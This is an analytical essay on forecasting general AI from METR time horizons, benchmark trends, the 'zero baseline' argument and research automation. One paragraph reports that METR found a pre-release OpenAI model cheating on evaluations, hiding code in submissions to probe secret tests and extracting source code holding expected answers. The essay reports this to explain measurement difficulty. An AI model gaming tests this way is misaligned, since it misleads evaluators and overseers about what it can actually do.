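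The calculation assumes that the starting point of 16 hours is right, that the doubling time stays constant, and that month-long tasks are just longer versions of the ones METR has tested. An error in the starting point has a limited effect. If the true horizon was eight hours, the calculation requires one more doubling, which adds between three and six and a half months.

It also assumes that success half the time is enough. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A working month is also about ten times as long as 16 hours, so if the gap between the two horizons stays that wide, someone who needs 80% success on month-long work will wait roughly twice as long as someone who needs 50%. Some work needs success rates of 98% or more, which METR has too few tasks to measure.

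### How much the readings depend on the test

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR has timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest take. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four.

Errors of this size tend to inflate the longest horizons, because a task is more likely to be among the longest on the list if someone has overestimated its length. One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to between 7 and 8, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

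A few tasks can also change a model's measured time horizon. Excluding the tasks METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar problems elsewhere. The scores may therefore be legitimate, but a measure of general progress should not depend so much on a few problems.

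Failing easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes in the data, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so the gap between the two horizons depends partly on the choice of curve.

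Cheating by models also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Analysts can count them as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and the resulting horizon measures something different in each case. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or may simply have found an easier way to pass.

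### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and a small, biased group of human testers. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. They come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish it much sooner. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

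*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, cites OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. They show that the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting a curve like METR's to the two new figures gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each date, but it suggests that the horizon doubles every five or six months, from a far lower level than METR's chart shows. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

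Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures support the first claim well, but whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast. If horizons in real work are always a seventh as long as on METR's tasks, a forecaster should push the date later by nearly three doublings, or about a year at four months each. If they also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer with every doubling. Naam's evidence for slower growth includes OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, a short period for judging a trend.

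Horizons also don't measure cost. METR limits how long each attempt can run and how much text the model can produce, but two models with the same horizon can cost very different amounts to run. Extra inference compute can raise a model's scores, as Toby Ord found for o1, so some growth in horizons could come from spending more on each attempt. If so, models would be able to complete longer tasks before it was affordable to use them for those tasks.

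At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent work costs around $53. The rise in spending reflects more hours of use as well as any change in price, so it doesn't show that the cost per task is rising. But at $53 an hour, an agent that fails half its tasks is not obviously cheaper than a person.

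### An exponential or an S-curve

An exponential and the first half of an S-curve look much alike, so a few years of doubling cannot show that doubling will continue. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On this curve, growth began to slow at the inflection point, 6 June 2025.

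The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a model with a five-minute horizon and one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. An error of a factor of two is only a few minutes for the weaker model but an hour or more for the stronger one, so the latest models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that differences like this make the comparison with METR's exponential unfair.

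The simple S-curve has since predicted progress poorly. A curve of this type reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models in the data had horizons of a bit under two hours, implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was already nearly five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Even after large corrections for noise, Opus 4.6 is far above the ceiling.

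Their other model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies one S-curve for the base language model by another for the gains from reasoning. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the product growing, so overall progress may look exponential until new technologies stop arriving. They estimated that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. This model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the Opus results are a weak test of it. The exponential growth METR reported in November counts against an early plateau, but a few months are not enough to rule one out.

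METR argues on its website against using S-curves because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and fitting an S-curve only to its early part can give wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it does not show that there is none. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot settle the matter, and regard continued exponential growth as plausible. In their model, the forecast depends on whether researchers will find something else that helps as much as reasoning did, which we cannot learn by fitting a curve to past horizons.

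### Whether twice the hours means twice the ability

A deeper objection to reading exponential progress from METR's chart is that the exponential may come from using task length as the unit. METR's curve has nearly the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. Because METR gives each model all the tasks, the share a model completes largely determines its horizon.

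The tasks range from one second to just under 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would mean completing about another 6% of the tasks. If models then gained six percentage points every four months, the same results would show a linear rise in test scores and an exponential rise in the horizon measured in hours.

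Treating hours literally as units of ability has odd consequences. The horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 399 minutes. By this measure, one new version of one company's model was a greater advance than all previous progress in AI, including the invention of neural networks. The 320-minute figure predates the March correction, which lowered recent horizons, so correcting it would make the comparison even more lopsided.

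On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.2 doublings, and the progress from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5 is 14.2 doublings. This scale fits most people's impressions much better. It also fits how people differ in speed. METR's analysis treats the variation among its testers as multiplicative, with one person taking two or three times as long as another rather than a fixed number of minutes longer. If the time a task takes multiplies with each equal step in difficulty, steadily growing ability would produce exponentially growing horizons.

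METR's defenders can reply that hours are not an arbitrary relabelling of a score. METR timed the tasks independently of the models, and task length might have been a poor predictor of whether a model could do them. For a sample of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours involved, and a model's success. On METR's own tasks, length does predict success, which makes the horizon useful for forecasting. A forecast of a 167-hour horizon in 2027 can be right whichever scale best describes ability, but the chart alone cannot show that ability itself is growing exponentially.

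The apparent acceleration since 2024 may also result from the mix of tasks. METR's set combines very short software tasks, most of which take seconds, with longer projects that have many steps. Because small gains in reliability compound over many steps, the longer tasks may show larger differences between models. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

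### What a month-long horizon would leave open

A model with a month-long (167-hour) horizon on METR's tasks would be extremely useful for software, but it would not necessarily be general. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen. If that gap persisted, the same model would have a horizon of about 100 minutes to four hours on those tasks.

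Long projects also differ from short ones in how much they depend on other people. All the tasks in METR's earlier sets are self-contained, whereas most month-long human projects involve other people. An employee might ask a manager what matters most, or drop half the plan after learning that a customer has changed their mind. A model could complete a month of well-specified programming without being able to do any of this. METR makes the same point about a three-year horizon, which might mean doing a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback or doing the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so its data don't show which of these a model could do.

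The tasks are also a biased sample of the work that is hard for AI. Like other benchmark designers, METR mostly picks tasks just beyond current models. It also needs tasks that software can score, which are the type that developers train models on. METR's November update includes some of the work that this leaves out. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has to take especially long, so models with a longer time horizon would not necessarily be able to do either.

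General AI might not have a finite time horizon. A person can work on a problem for decades by taking notes, correcting mistakes and asking for help, and a system with the same skills might succeed at tasks as long as any that people can complete. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially as models approached general AI. How much faster is largely guesswork. According to METR, the predicted arrival of an automated programmer in one AI Futures Project forecasting model ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on the single parameter that controls this.

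## The argument that growth from zero stays at zero

A time horizon can double because it starts above zero. GPT-4's was 3.5 minutes, and the best models reached half a day in fewer than eight doublings. According to the zero-baseline argument, current AI has none of the ability needed for general AI, so doubling that ability, or multiplying it by a thousand, would still leave it at zero.

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on what is supposed to be zero. There are at least four candidates, and they lead to different conclusions.

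### Four quantities that could be zero

| What is zero | Formula | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The level of general ability | A(t) = A₀ × G^t, with A₀ = 0 | A stays at zero for any growth factor G |
| The response to compute | A = A₀ × (C / C₀)^ε, with ε = 0 | A stays at A₀ however much compute grows |
| A test score | S(A) = 0, therefore A = 0 | AI has made no progress so far |
| AI's contribution to research | E = H + qN, with q = 0 | More AI labour adds no research effort |

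Here A is general ability, C is compute and S is the score on a test of general ability. E is total research effort, H is the human part of it, N is the amount of AI labour and q is how much each unit of that labour contributes. In the first two formulas, A has a true zero, which no existing test provides.

Bouchard comes close to stating the argument. In one post, Bouchard lists six research problems that stand in the way of general AI: planning tasks that contain other tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard concludes that language models have made "no progress on any of these problems". In a comment under *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard calls language models "just another narrow AI", in the same category as the Go program AlphaGo. Bouchard also tells Mathers that he should now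 consider very rapid AI progress no more likely than he did in 2018.

The post above that comment is more guarded. Bouchard takes generalisation as the main measure and doubts that there has been much progress in ten years: "Maybe a little, but not a lot." Bouchard also accepts that AI now learns from less data than it did a decade ago, though the improvement has not been nearly fast enough, and that scaling may improve generalisation very slightly. The multiplication argument only works with zero, not with a small amount.

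Other sceptics, such as Marcus (2025) in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argue instead that pure scaling has failed to produce general AI despite investment of around half a trillion dollars. General AI has not arrived, but abilities can improve a lot without reaching that goal, so this claim could be true whether more compute improves them greatly or not at all.

### Small is very different from zero

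If general ability grows exponentially, a lower starting point delays the goal by a fixed number of doublings:

extra doublings = log₂(how many times lower the start is)

Starting 100 times lower adds 6.6 doublings, and starting a million times lower adds about 20. If ability doubled every four months, the delays would be 2.2 years and 6.6 years. So a sceptic who thinks AI has a hundredth of the general ability that enthusiasts think it has, but who agrees with them on the growth rate, should forecast general AI about two years later than they do.

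A weak response to compute is a much stronger objection to scaling than a starting value of zero. If compute grows 5× a year and ε is 0.1, general ability grows by about 17% a year and doubles every 4.3 years. If ε is 0.01, it takes 43 years to double. So Bouchard's remark that scaling barely improves generalisation would, if true, be a good reason to expect little from scaling alone, even if general ability starts above zero.

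A baseline near zero can also make progress look faster than it was. Mathers tells Bouchard that in 2018 AI could do roughly nothing outside specialised uses, but that by 2025 Claude had raised a clever objection to one of his philosophical ideas. He had not thought of the objection himself and was fairly sure it was not in the literature. Bouchard replies that AI could already do a good deal in 2018, so Mathers has set his baseline too low and overestimated the progress since. Mathers concedes that he was inexact.

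Bouchard's two positions are consistent if narrow skills were already well above zero in 2018 while general ability was about zero then and still is. But this requires some way to tell narrow skills from general ability before seeing the results. If every new success counts as a narrow skill because a machine has managed it, general ability will remain at zero whatever AI does.

### Forty years of Cyc

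The history of Cyc supports the argument better than anything in current AI. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter it as logical statements. To understand that Napoleon had died and that Wellington was saddened, for example, Cyc would need information about death, war, France and why someone might mourn an enemy. Lenat called this stage of manual entry "priming the knowledge pump". He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading, and that once it had read everything, it would run its own experiments.

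Cyc's stock of knowledge grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every six years. Lenat's 1995 article *CYC* describes about a million statements, which a team wrote by hand over 100 person-years. According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, the total eventually reached about 30 million, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

Cyc never gained the ability that was supposed to follow. Around 1990, Lenat expected it to have enough hand-entered knowledge by 1995 to start learning on its own. In 2001, he expected it to have 100 million statements by 2007 and to know as much as a typical person. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever developed general intelligence.

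Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had measured progress toward general AI by the number of statements and set the goal at 100 million. The number had to grow by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, which at six years each gives an arrival date of about 2035. The number of statements could reach 100 million on schedule without general AI arriving.

Cyc therefore shows that an input can grow exponentially for decades without producing the ability its makers want. It does not show that the ability was exactly zero, because nobody had a good measurement of how Cyc's abilities changed as it grew. Cyc was never tested on public benchmarks, and few researchers outside Lenat's company used it.

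Adding compute has worked better than adding statements to Cyc did. It has reliably lowered prediction error, and scores on many kinds of test have risen as compute has grown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that compute growth probably drove the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, the paper finds that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If compute had no effect on these abilities, a slowdown in compute would not delay them.

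The paper's own experiments are limited, and a sceptic can answer that software tasks do not measure general ability. But a sceptic who says this can no longer cite Cyc's failure at useful tasks as evidence about general ability while disregarding language models' success at them.

### How growth can start from nothing

Exponential growth is also a poor description of how abilities begin. Every ability that AI has today was once missing, and researchers created the first systems that had it. A model of growth should therefore include what people add from outside:

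dA/dt = gA + s

The term gA is growth from ability that already exists, and s is the amount that research adds each year whether or not there is anything to build on. If A starts at zero and both rates are constant:

A(t) = (s / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose general ability starts at zero, outside research adds one unit a year, and existing ability doubles every year. Ability reaches 1.4 units after one year, 45 after five and about 1,480 after ten. Without the doubling, it would reach only ten units after ten years. If outside research stopped after the first year, ability would still reach about 740 units by the tenth, half as much as if the research had continued.

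So a zero baseline keeps general ability at zero only if s is also zero. Bouchard does not think s will be zero forever, and expects researchers to find the missing knowledge at some point. Bouchard sees no particular reason to expect this soon, though, and says it might take much more than 100 years. This doubt about the date is reasonable, but it comes from a view about how research will go and gets no support from the zero baseline.

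The equation can also describe growth that doesn't compound. In 1976 Lenat built AM, a program that explored mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, then stopped making discoveries. Each discovery used about 24 rules and each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries, so there were about as many discoveries as rules. AM could not invent new rules. When Lenat added some, it made a few more discoveries and stopped again. In the equation, AM had an outside source, s, but g was close to zero.

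Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could write new rules but still stalled. Cyc was another attempt to make progress compound, in which each statement was supposed to make later ones easier to add. The cost of adding a statement fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Liu thinks this could be due to ordinary practice, or to later statements being mostly business rules that someone had already written down. A forecaster who expects a new ability to compound needs evidence that it does, and the equation cannot provide that evidence.

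Compute growth can matter even while a necessary method is missing. Suppose that general ability is a product:

A = m × f(C)

Here m is zero until someone discovers the method and one afterwards, while f(C) is what the method can achieve with compute C. Before the discovery, A is zero and compute growth seems to achieve nothing. Afterwards, developers can immediately run the method on all the compute they have built up.

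A commenter replying to Bouchard makes roughly this point, noting that there were only one or two papers about large language models in 2018. Seven years later there were 40,000, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter thinks the next method could develop faster because researchers now have far more compute and better software. Another commenter doubts that all the tools built for present methods would work for the next one. Bouchard adds that seven years have not taken language models to general AI, so their history cannot show that seven years would be enough for a successor. Bouchard is right, but that history still shows that a method's first results may tell us little about its next decade.

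### What a score of zero shows

A zero on a test of general ability seems like direct evidence that a system has none. But even a perfect test would leave some doubt, because a system can fail every question by chance. If it solves each of n puzzles with probability p, then:

P(score is zero) = (1 − p)^n

A system that solves 1% of puzzles like these has a 37% chance of failing all 100 in a set. One that solves 3% has about a 5% chance. Zero out of 100 is therefore good evidence that the success rate is below 3%, but even a rate that low could matter if it were growing quickly.

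A system that fails a puzzle may also still have some of the abilities the puzzle requires. The scores show a floor effect, in which a system that can manage most steps of a puzzle gets the same score as one that can manage none, just as the two early GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum tested the argument fairly clearly. Bouchard had posted an earlier forecast there, signed only "Yarrow". That post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025), predicted that general AI would be neither present nor imminent on that date. One reason was that leading models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation had released the puzzles about two weeks earlier, in March 2025.

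In the comments, Bouchard wrote that a chart of the GPT models' results would be mostly a flat line, and listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, that all scored 0.0%. Only o1-pro and o3 had scored above zero, both under 5%.

One commenter replied that this is how exponential growth looks at the start. A version of o1 had scored 0.8%, and a version of o3 scored 4% about a year later. The commenter called this about two doublings a year, but warned that it was foolish to forecast from so few points. Bouchard joked that a rise from 0.0% to 4.0% is infinitely fast. His better objection was that doubling in a day, as when someone eats one sandwich on Monday and two on Tuesday, means little unless the growth continues.

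Others questioned the zeros. The foundation's announcement had no results for five of the seven models. It gave 0.0% for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini only under restricted conditions, and the public leaderboard listed them at 0.8% and 1.5%. So the flat line was partly a guess, though probably a close one, about models that nobody in the discussion had results for. One critic suggested that scores might jump within a generation or two, as they had on other benchmarks.

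The near-zero scores of early 2025 did not prevent rapid progress. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra includes a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Two doublings a year from 4% would have given only about 28% by then, so even the commenter who saw exponential growth in the early scores would have predicted too low a score.

It's harder to say what those first scores meant. The older models may have had some of the relevant ability but too little to finish a puzzle. Or reasoning training may have added something new, since the models with the highest early scores had all gone through it. That addition would be a contribution from s in the equation for growth from nothing. Both explanations fit the data, and under either one it would have been wrong to extend the flat line.

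Bouchard had said in advance that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress towards general AI, and that several years without one would show slow progress or none. On this view, even a score of 100% would not show that a system was general AI. By Bouchard's own test, "no progress" is no longer accurate, although the field has not reached general AI.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had made a similar distinction about the first version. He wrote in January 2025 that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that passing reveals little about how close the system is to human intelligence. Models had largely solved ARC-AGI-1 by the time of the April exchange, so if Chollet is right about what his test measures, AI's fluid intelligence was already above zero.

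The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, where the best score on the foundation's standard software rose from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months. Because designers choose tasks that current models fail, scores on each new test in a series could start near zero, however much the models had improved since the last one.

Bouchard also compares these gains with AlphaGo's Elo rating, which rose rapidly between 2014 and 2017 without bringing general AI any closer. The ARC scores could likewise reflect a narrow skill at small puzzles and games, perhaps one that developers now train for. This is a fair reason not to treat a score of 95% as a sign of nearly general ability. But if the test measures only a narrow skill, the zero scores of 2025 were not evidence that general ability was zero.

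### A flat line on real work

In the discussion of *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard proposes a wide variety of realistic, hand-graded tasks as a better measure than benchmarks. AI would have to succeed on these tasks as often as people do. Bouchard expects the result to be roughly a flat line at zero instead of METR's exponential.

Realistic tasks and human graders would be an improvement, but the required success rate also keeps a model's score at zero while the model improves. If people succeed 99% of the time, a model that goes from 50% to 90% and then to 98% fails the standard each time. Its line stays at zero until shortly before it matches people, so the chart shows when AI has reached human reliability but gives almost no warning beforehand.

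If METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is extended to 99% success, the model's time horizon falls from 12 hours to about 20 seconds, which would look like zero on a chart marked in hours. But if the curve keeps the same shape, the 20-second horizon doubles as often as the 12-hour one. The exact figure is unreliable, but the calculation shows that a demanding standard can make a growing horizon look like zero.

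OpenAI's records of its researchers' work show that its agents' success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October 2026. The success rate is still zero on some other real tasks, such as designing useful new tests of AI for METR. A forecaster can treat those zeros as a sign of present weakness without assuming that the next model will also fail every time.

Small effects are also hard to detect in economic statistics. Bouchard's April 2025 post also cites the lack of a clear effect on productivity, and a large survey of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark found that using language models had changed earnings and hours worked by less than 1%. If AI were adding 0.01% to output and that contribution doubled every year, it would take 6.6 years to reach 1%, and statisticians would have trouble detecting it for most of that time.

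### Multiplying AI researchers by 25

The remaining version concerns research done by AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year. This growth comes from better algorithms and from more compute for training and running models. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort will grow much faster and speed up technological progress.

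The condition matters, because rapid growth in a tiny quantity has little effect at first. Suppose human effort starts at 100 units and grows 4% a year, while useful AI effort starts at 0.01 units and grows 25-fold:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth in total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 104 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 2 | 108 | 6.25 | 10% |
| 3 | 112 | 156 | 135% |

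If AI effort started 100 times lower, the same thing would happen about 1.4 years later, but it would never happen if effort started at zero. An observer in the first year could easily confuse the two cases.

Bouchard thinks AI contributes nothing to research, apart from helping people find information as a search engine does. An AI that cannot do research cannot discover what it would need to start. One that could do research would already be close to general AI, so automating research could not make general AI arrive sooner.

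This works against a story in which AI supplies its own missing ability without human help. It overlooks AI that does part of a researcher's job. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / k)

A system does not have to be general to speed up research. Even a search engine that removed 5% of the work would make researchers about 5% faster, and they might find the missing method a little sooner.

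The same formula limits what a 25-fold increase can do. In a reply to a critic, one of the two co-authors gives the example of tasks that take 20% of a researcher's time. Doing them 1,000 times faster speeds up the researcher by only 25%, because the other 80% takes as long as before. If 90% of the work were automated at that speed, the researcher would be almost ten times as fast. The zero-baseline argument is right only about the part of research that AI cannot do, where having 25 times as many systems that fail at a task adds nothing.

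That critic was James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher. He objected that the comparison is unequal, but did not claim that AI's contribution was zero. The estimate for AI includes its better hardware and performance, while the estimate for people mostly counts researchers, although they also get better computers and tools every year. This is a good objection to the exact ratio, but people's productivity would have to rise enormously to close a gap between 25-fold growth and 4%.

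His doubts about extrapolation are more serious. The growth factors depend on each other, so if algorithms improve more slowly, investors will probably spend less on compute. Many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. An AI workforce that starts very small would have to grow at the 25-fold rate for years before it mattered, and a slowdown during that time could leave it small.

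In 2025, Fodor also found little evidence that AI would soon match human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse had relied on multiple-choice science questions, machine-learning exercises and software tasks, and Fodor knew of no case in which a language model had significantly sped up scientific research. OpenAI's figures for its research agents and the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that AI's contribution to research is still zero, but they don't establish how large it is.

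### Claims that do not need a zero

The list of six unsolved problems contains a better argument than the one about multiplication. If general AI needs a solution to every one of them, its date depends on whichever takes longest:

arrival date = the latest of the six solution dates

If each of the six problems has an independent 50% chance of being solved by 2035, the chance that all six are solved by then is 1.6%. At 90% each, it is 53%. Fast progress on five would not help if the sixth remained open, so average benchmark scores could rise for years with little effect on the arrival date.

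The chances are probably not independent, because one discovery might solve several of the problems. General AI also may not need all six solved. For example, a system with very broad training might do most jobs without learning as efficiently as a person. Still, evidence on each problem can support or weaken this argument, and partial progress does not refute it.

Of the four versions of the argument, the one that infers zero ability from a zero score fails. AI's contribution to research is probably no longer zero either, though it may be for important parts of the work. The claim that compute does nothing for general ability is too strong, but the effect could be very weak, which would make compute growth nearly useless for forecasting. The claim that general ability itself is zero could still be right if an essential method is missing. The arrival date would then depend on when that method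 is discovered. If the chance of finding it were 5% a year, the chance of finding it within ten years would be about 40%. We can't work out whether 5% is the right figure from either the zero or the growth rate of compute.

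## Whether benchmark gains show the distance travelled

The distance-travelled view starts from the gains that the zero-baseline argument dismisses. AI models have gone from failing most tests to passing many of them, so on this view the field must have covered much of the way to general AI. The share covered would be:

distance travelled = (best score now − starting score) / (score of general AI − starting score)

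If the starting score was 20, the best model now scores 170 and general AI would score 220, the field is 75% of the way there. This calculation rests on four premises:

1. General AI is a definite destination, with a place on the scale.
2. The tests sample the abilities that general AI needs.
3. Gains on the tests carry over to abilities that nobody has tested.
4. Equal gains in score are equal amounts of progress.

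The Epoch Capabilities Index can't show what fraction of the distance to general AI has been covered, because equal gains in points may not represent equal progress and nobody has shown what general AI would score. A more modest version of the view doesn't need this fraction, because it holds only that few of the necessary abilities are still missing. That could be true even if nobody can say how much each ability matters.

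### Why test scores might be a good guide

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single general ability explains all the scores, a mathematics test also partly measures other skills, and gaps in what the tests cover matter less. 80,000 Hours gives some direct evidence of such transfer: OpenAI's o1 became better at legal reasoning, although the company doesn't seem to have trained it for that.

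Models have also passed a series of tests that experts expected to require new ideas. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained on text would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer, but that others fail even with half an hour of Google searches. GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, and o1 scored about 70% a year later, roughly the level of the specialists.

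Even people who expected fast progress have underestimated it. The 80,000 Hours article reports its author's August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to the article, models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

This record is a good reason to doubt claims that models won't do well on a particular test until there is a breakthrough. But it includes only tests that somebody could write down and mark. In at least one case there was also a breakthrough, since o1's GPQA score was due to a new kind of training.

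The correlation between benchmarks is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are built with more compute and better methods, so they improve at everything developers work on. The correlation doesn't show whether they improve as much at things developers neglect.

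### Speed and distance

Dario Amodei had said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests general AI by 2026 or 2027. In *AI is Racing Forward*, a 2024 post on the blog Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman agreed that progress was astonishingly fast but thought general AI was not near. He compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which can go very fast and still have most of the ocean ahead of it.

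Newman mainly argues that researchers test what is easy to test. For instance, they give an AI the bar exam instead of a legal practice to run. An exam question needs little outside context and has a clear right answer, which also makes it the easiest kind of task to train on. People therefore judge AI mostly on the work that suits it best. Newman listed tasks that nobody could yet hand to an AI: managing a room of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel, working out why a team is underperforming, planning a marketing campaign and reminiscing with an old friend.

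He also imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, played with teammates or wrestled. The robot follows fixed plans and can't react to anyone. Its four medals didn't reveal this because none of those sports required it to react to others.

Newman did not claim that his argument proves general AI is far away. One reader wrote that he wouldn't draw that conclusion from it, but agreed that it makes dates much harder to predict. That seems right. There could be many unseen obstacles or none, so the argument mainly widens the range of plausible dates. Newman's best evidence that some obstacles need new ideas was o1's training method. But o1 appeared only 18 months after GPT-4, so obstacles that need new ideas don't necessarily take long to overcome.

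Another reader objected that AI couldn't do most of the five tasks because it lacked access, not intelligence. It would probably do fine, the reader said, if given the team's emails, or years of messages and photos shared with the old friend. This is a fair point about the old friend but less convincing about the team, because an AI that has read all the emails still has to work out what is wrong, and the reader had not tried giving one the emails.

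Some of these limits have eased since 2024. Agents now do work that needs far more context, especially in programming. 80,000 Hours quotes Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund. In January 2026 he described AI's output as a few insightful sentences followed by garbage. In May he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. In March, The New York Times found that most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists, though this doesn't show that AI can construct a tight plot. Large groups of agents can also work together, which Newman's robot could not do, but so far they have mostly worked with each other rather than with people.

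Progress on the classroom or the underperforming team is much less evident. 80,000 Hours still lists tasks without clear success criteria among AI's weaknesses, along with the inability to keep learning after training.

### A soaring score in one skill

AlphaGo's Elo rating is the standard example of a score that rose without any gain in general ability. A program that gained 2,000 points would be a 100,000-to-1 favourite against its earlier version, yet AlphaGo could still only play Go. Skill at Go is partly a measure of intelligence in people, and anyone who used it to measure machines would have wrongly concluded that they had made great progress towards general intelligence.

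*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) sensibly argues that a program that trained on one game and then played many others well would have been much more impressive than AlphaGo. Language models do far better on that sort of test than AlphaGo did, since one model can write code, translate and explain chemistry. Comparing them to AlphaGo is therefore a bit unfair, but it does show that the size of a gain alone is not evidence of its breadth.

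Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, draws a general objection from the example. People need flexible intelligence to play chess or win quiz shows, but machines have done both without it. A test that measures intelligence in people may therefore measure something else in a machine. Psychologists validate their tests by checking that scores predict how well people do at other things, but Fodor finds that benchmark designers rarely do this.

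Training for a test makes the problem worse. Coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test but makes those scores worse predictors of other performance. Fodor cites an experiment in which training language models on practice questions doubled their scores on the corresponding tests, while training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. In another study, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a set of public physics questions but only 26% of freshly generated ones.

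He also noticed that human experts scored four times as well as non-experts on GPQA's hardest questions, and twice as well on the easier ones. The language models scored about the same on both sets of questions, which suggests that they weren't solving them the way the experts did.

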